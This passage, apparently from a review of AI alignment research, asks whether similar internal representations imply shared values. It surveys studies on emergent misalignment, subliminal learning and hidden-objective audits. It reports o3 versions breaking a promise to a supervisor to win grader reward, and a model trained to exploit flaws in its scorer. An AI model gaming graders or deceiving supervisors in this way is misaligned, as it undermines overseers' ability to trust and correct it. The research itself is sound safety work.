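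In the learning phase, the agent made 1,000 choices among 25 of the actions, with ten on offer each time, and received a reward close to the average human rating. In the test phase, it chose among the other 25 actions without learning anything further. An action with a rating below 50 counted as bad. The table shows how strongly the results correlated with the match between the agent's similarities and people's:

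| Scale | Reward while learning | Bad actions while learning | Reward on new actions | Bad actions on new actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morality | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.63 | −0.69 |
| Integrity | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.61 | −0.51 |
| Honesty | 0.08 | −0.12 | 0.41 | −0.29 |
| Fairness | 0.15 | −0.18 | 0.35 | −0.34 |
| Difficulty | 0.13 | −0.17 | −0.24 | 0.22 |

On new actions, agents with more human-like similarities did better on nine of the ten scales. The exception was difficulty, and Wynn and colleagues suspect this is because people differ too much in what they find hard. The evidence for safer learning is weaker. While learning, agents with more human-like similarities took fewer bad actions on six scales but slightly more on the other four, including morality and integrity.

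These correlations compare models that differ in many ways besides their geometry. In a further experiment, Wynn and colleagues gradually changed each model's table of similarities into the human one, and performance improved on every measure. This is good evidence that the geometry itself affected performance.

One of the agents' learning rules shows why. It predicts the value of new actions as

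ŷ = K*ᵀ K⁻¹ y

where y lists the rewards received so far, K holds the similarities among the actions already tried, and K* holds their similarities to the new ones. Suppose an agent has received −2 for stealing candy and +1 for walking a neighbour's dog, and that these two actions have a similarity of 0. If stealing a wallet has a similarity of 0.8 to stealing candy and 0 to walking the dog, the agent predicts −1.6 for it and avoids it. An agent that swapped those two similarities would predict +0.8 and might steal the wallet.

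Under the same formula, an agent can learn opposite values with the same geometry. If the trainer reverses every reward, y becomes −y and every prediction changes sign, so the first agent expects +1.6 for stealing the wallet. Human-like similarities would help it learn these reversed values just as quickly.

A control experiment by Wynn and colleagues supports a similar point with real data. When they rewarded agents for choosing actions with long descriptions, an agent with human similarities still earned an average of 70, compared with 80 for an agent whose similarities reflected length. When they rewarded morality instead, the agent with human similarities earned 80 and the length-based agent earned 44. Human geometry was much better for learning human values, but an agent that had it still pursued whatever the researchers rewarded.

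The first version of *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* used only simulated morality scores and called representational alignment "a necessary (although not sufficient) condition" for value alignment. The published version calls it "helpful (although not sufficient)", which fits the results better. In the simulations, a standard method that treats each action separately, without using similarities between actions, did better than agents whose similarities were badly wrong. An agent can therefore learn which familiar actions people approve of without a human-like geometry, but it will have no basis for judging new ones.

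The effect was also much smaller in chat models. When nine of them played the same game in text, the correlation between representational alignment and reward was 0.1. Most chose fewer than one immoral action on average, so there was little room for improvement.

### Models with a common origin and different aims

Training copies of one model toward opposite goals would test more directly whether similar systems can have different goals. In an early, accidental case in 2019, Daniel Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI were training a language model on human ratings when a coding error reversed the sign of the reward. The error also reversed a penalty that normally kept the model close to ordinary language, so the model still wrote fluently. Raters had been told to give sexually explicit text very low scores, so the model learned to produce it.

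Other researchers have created such differences on purpose. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit supposed flaws in the automatic system that scored its answers, for example by adding chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong. They asked four teams who did not know about this objective to investigate the model. Three teams found the objective, but the fourth, which had no access to the model's internals or training data, did not.

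In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied a difference in aims that arose in ordinary training. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 from several stages of one reinforcement learning run, without safety training, to test whether each version aimed to do what its developers wanted or what its grader, the automatic process that scored its work, would reward. Both aims lead to the same behaviour when the grader rewards what the developers want, so observing the model in such cases can't distinguish them.

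The researchers separated the two aims by changing the model's beliefs. They trained one copy on invented documents saying that the grader rewards finishing a task at any cost while OpenAI's leaders want honesty, and another copy on documents saying the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, in a task that it could complete only by breaking the promise. The table shows how often it did so:

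| Version of o3 | Grader rewards completion, leaders want honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leaders want completion |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

A model that followed the leaders would break its promise more often in the second column. Both versions favoured the grader, the late version far more strongly. The same trend appeared in coding style, such as the choice between single and double quotation marks, although it was weaker on some tasks. When the documents set users against leaders and did not involve the grader, the results changed much less over training. Højmark and colleagues note that all these results come from one training run.

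None of these three studies set out to measure how similar the paired models' geometry was. Long training can change a model's representations a great deal, so even two stages of one training run with opposite aims can't be assumed to have matching geometry. The o3 study does show how to detect a difference in goals by changing what a system believes will achieve each goal and observing which way its behaviour moves.

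### Directions that change behaviour

Researchers have also looked for internal causes of differences in models' behaviour. Much of this work concerns emergent misalignment, in which training a model on narrow bad examples, such as insecure code or reckless medical advice, makes it behave badly on unrelated questions. Anna Soligo and colleagues found in 2025 that separately trained models with emergent misalignment had similar directions in activation space associated with the bad behaviour. They also reduced the behaviour in one model by using a direction from another.

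*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) compared three versions of one 14-billion-parameter model. Other researchers had trained one version on bad medical advice, one on risky financial advice and one on extreme sports. Training had moved the activations of all three in nearly the same direction, with a similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.11 for random changes.

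Nadaf then tested a small group of directions taken from the original model, before any of this training. To find them, he had the model read the same answers twice, once after a description of the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a description of the same speaker as careful. The difference between the two sets of activations gave the directions. He removed them from the model or added them to it, and used random directions for comparison:

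| Intervention | Effect of the chosen directions | Effect of random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Remove them throughout training on bad advice | misaligned answers fall from 27.7% to 0% | 27.5% remain |
| Remove them after training | 36% of the misalignment disappears | almost no change |
| Add them to the original model | misaligned answers rise from 0% to as much as 45.4% | none appear |

In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) looked for shared components in three versions of a smaller model, each trained on one of the same three subjects. They examined 368 attention heads, small parts of the network that carry information from one word to another. For each version, they picked the five heads that contributed most to its misalignment direction, and three heads appeared in all three lists. Restoring the original behaviour of the five heads reduced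 misaligned answers from 50.7 to 12.5 percent in the finance model, from 41.7 to 11.1 percent in the sports model, and from 38.9 to 22.9 percent in the medical model. Restoring random heads had little effect. The test used only nine questions, with 16 answers to each.

The guard and host robots show why such interventions are better evidence than a similarity score. RSA and CKA give the two robots a perfect score even though their goals are opposite. Suppose a researcher raises the second number in one outcome's activation vector while each robot is comparing outcomes. Both robots become more likely to bring about that outcome, so the researcher learns that the second number acts as value and that higher is better. The researcher can then read each robot's ranking from the second numbers for the three outcomes: C, B, A for the guard and A, B, C for the host. If two robots had the same activation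 vectors but opposite readouts, the intervention would make one robot more likely to bring about the outcome and the other less likely.

But a model can have such a direction without having the corresponding goal. Nadaf's original model already contained the directions and gave no misaligned answers until he moved its activations further along them. Two models can therefore share a direction for recklessness when only one of them is reckless, just as the two robots share a dimension for value but rank opposite outcomes highest.

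The directions may also represent something broader than misaligned aims. In Nadaf's study, removing them during training also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad advice. Nadaf acknowledges that this might have removed the model's ability to represent a bad character at all. Haseeb and Tahir say their directions could include differences in content or style. In both studies, all the versions came from one starting model, which could be the source of the similarity.

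Researchers use the same approach for other traits. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes persona vectors, which are directions for character traits. An automatic procedure takes a plain-language description of a trait and finds its direction by subtracting averages, as with concepts. Subtracting the persona vector while the model writes can suppress the trait, and tracking activations along it can help developers notice when the trait appears. A trait such as recklessness affects how a model pursues many goals, so a shared persona vector is better evidence of a shared way of acting than of a shared goal.

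### A preference passed on through numbers

Models with a common origin can pass traits to each other through seemingly unrelated data. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues told a language model that it loved owls and had it write lists of numbers. They removed any references to owls from the lists and trained another copy of the model on them. That copy then named owls as its favourite animal more often. The researchers called this effect subliminal learning.

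Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, traced much of the effect to a single direction. The instruction to love an animal shifts the first model's activations by roughly the same vector whatever the question, and training on the numbers shifts the student's activations in a similar direction. When Blank and colleagues removed this direction from the first model while it wrote the numbers, the student acquired almost none of the preference. When they reset a trained student's activations along its own learned direction to their original values, more than half of the effect disappeared. Adding that direction to a model that had not been trained on the numbers also produced the preference.

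A shift of this kind is especially hard for a similarity index to detect. If training adds the same vector v to every activation vector in a layer, the distances between inputs stay the same:

‖(x + v) − (y + v)‖ = ‖x − y‖

Suppose that a layer represents three questions as (0, 0), (3, 0) and (0, 4), and that the model mentions cats whenever the second number is above 5, so it mentions them in none of its answers. Adding (0, 6) to each point gives (0, 6), (3, 6) and (0, 10), and the model now mentions cats in all three answers. The distances between the points are still 3, 4 and 5, so RSA with Euclidean distances gives a perfect score when comparing the representations before and after the shift. CKA does too, because it centres the representations, which removes the shift. In real models the shift is only approximately constant across questions, and later layers can turn it into other changes.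 But at the layer where the shift occurs, both measures are largely insensitive to the change that alters the preference.

A common origin makes it much easier to pass on a preference. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that the two models must begin with the same weights, because otherwise the student could not connect the patterns in the numbers to the right preference. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, later showed that this is not strictly necessary. They compared small models from the Pythia family and measured how much more likely each student became to name the animal. The last column covers only the students that exceeded every comparison model:

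| What the two models shared | Students that exceeded every comparison model | Median increase among them |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights, but not the order of the training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Order of the training data, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

In a second family of models, OLMo, the median increase was 9.6 points when the two models were the same and between 2.1 and 3.4 points otherwise. In this family, sharing starting weights gave no advantage over sharing training data. Tang and colleagues also found that a preference could pass much more strongly from one model to another than in the opposite direction. RSA and CKA give a pair of models the same score in either order, so neither could predict such a difference alone.

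Subliminal learning shows that models with similar internals can acquire a preference from each other more easily, not that they already share it. In Cloud and colleagues' experiment, the two models had identical weights, but only one had been told to love owls.

It is unclear whether the student acquires a preference. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that earlier studies always used a model that favoured the animal in question, so the student might have learned to like owls or only to have owls in mind. Starting with a model that hates owls could distinguish the two. If its student still named owls as its favourite animal, the numbers would have passed on the concept but not the attitude. If the student avoided owls, they would have passed on the attitude too.

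### Reading a purpose from a difference

If similarity scores discard a constant shift, researchers can examine it directly. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 models trained for narrow purposes, such as treating false facts about baking as true, expressing a love of cats or giving risky financial advice. They ran each model and its original version on 10,000 ordinary texts unrelated to the narrow training. They then subtracted the original model's activations from the trained model's and averaged the differences across texts at each of the first five token positions.

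To interpret an average difference, the researchers inserted it into the model and looked at which words the model then predicted. These included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty" for the cat-loving model, and "stocks", "investments" and "high" for a model trained on risky financial advice. Adding more of the difference while a model wrote made its text resemble its special training data. For example, when asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, one model wrote something about cats and coffee.

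Minder and colleagues gave these results to an AI agent and asked it to work out what each model had been trained for. With five questions to the models, the agent identified the broad purpose in 91 percent of cases. An agent without the activation differences did so in 39 percent, even with 50 questions.

When two models have a common origin, the difference between them can reveal more about their goals than their overall similarity does. A similarity score includes everything the models still have in common, which is most of what they learned. Subtracting one model from the other removes what they share and leaves what the new training changed.

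However, the method reveals the subject of the training more clearly than the model's goals. The word "stocks", for example, is not enough to determine whether a model's goal is to help investors or ruin them. Using the activation differences alone, the agent recognised bad training data or abnormal behaviour in only three of the six models with emergent misalignment.

The traces also depend on narrow training. Mixing one ordinary text into the training data for every ten special ones made the traces much weaker. With equal amounts of both, the agent could no longer reliably identify the purpose. General training as a chat assistant left little or no trace. A model that acquired a goal gradually, during broad training, could therefore show no readable difference, so finding none would not be evidence that its goals had stayed the same.

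Subtraction also requires the two models' units to correspond. If the models started from different weights, researchers would first have to fit a mapping between them. A mapping of the form f(h) = Wh + b includes a constant b, which would absorb the kind of shift that Minder and colleagues measured.

### Comparing geometry with conduct and values

Potter, Eisape and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction*, tested whether models with similar geometry work well together. They had all 276 possible pairs of 23 language models, including each model with itself, play four cooperative games and do four creative tasks. Pairs with higher CKA scores did better in the games but produced less original writing. In one game, one player gave a one-word hint and the other guessed a secret word. The most similar pairs made about 66 percent more correct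 guesses than the least similar pairs. The associations remained after the researchers allowed for differences in size and ability.

Success in these games does not require shared goals. Two models may guess each other's words because they have similar word associations. Potter and colleagues suggest something like this, because the correlation they found was strongest in the early layers, which are closest to the words. Shared goals can also prevent cooperation. In another game, two players each demanded part of a dollar and got nothing if their demands totaled more than a dollar. Two identical players who both wanted 60 cents would get nothing. The study is also correlational, and copies of one model have far more in common than their geometry.

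Other studies examine how models represent values themselves. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz arranged basic human values in a circle, with compatible values such as benevolence and universalism next to each other and conflicting ones such as benevolence and achievement on opposite sides. *Steering Geometry* (2026) finds that language models represent compatible values with similar directions and conflicting values with dissimilar or opposed ones. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) also recovers the circle from ten directions in a model. However, *Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation* (2025) reports similar directions for security and self-direction, which Schwartz considered opposed.

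Even a perfect circle would not show which values a model holds, because in Schwartz's theory people with very different priorities share the same circle. Someone who lives for achievement and someone who lives for others can agree that achievement and helping others often conflict. A model with the human arrangement has learned how values relate to one another, but researchers would have to observe its choices to find out which values it puts first.

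Observing those choices reliably is also difficult. In *GYROval*, Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models pairs of acceptable actions that reflected different cultural values and recorded which ones they chose. Changing the role, subject or language of the questions could move a model's score by more than 20 percent of the scale, although the models' ranking stayed much the same. They also describe a study of 35 model configurations in which answers to a values questionnaire had almost no correlation (a median of 0.04) with how the same model completed descriptions of concrete situations. In another study, the weight that a probe of a model's activations assigned to a value correlated at only about 0.1 to 0.3 with the model's own ratings of the corresponding actions. So if a similarity score fails to predict two models' values, the measure of values may be as much at fault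 as the geometry.
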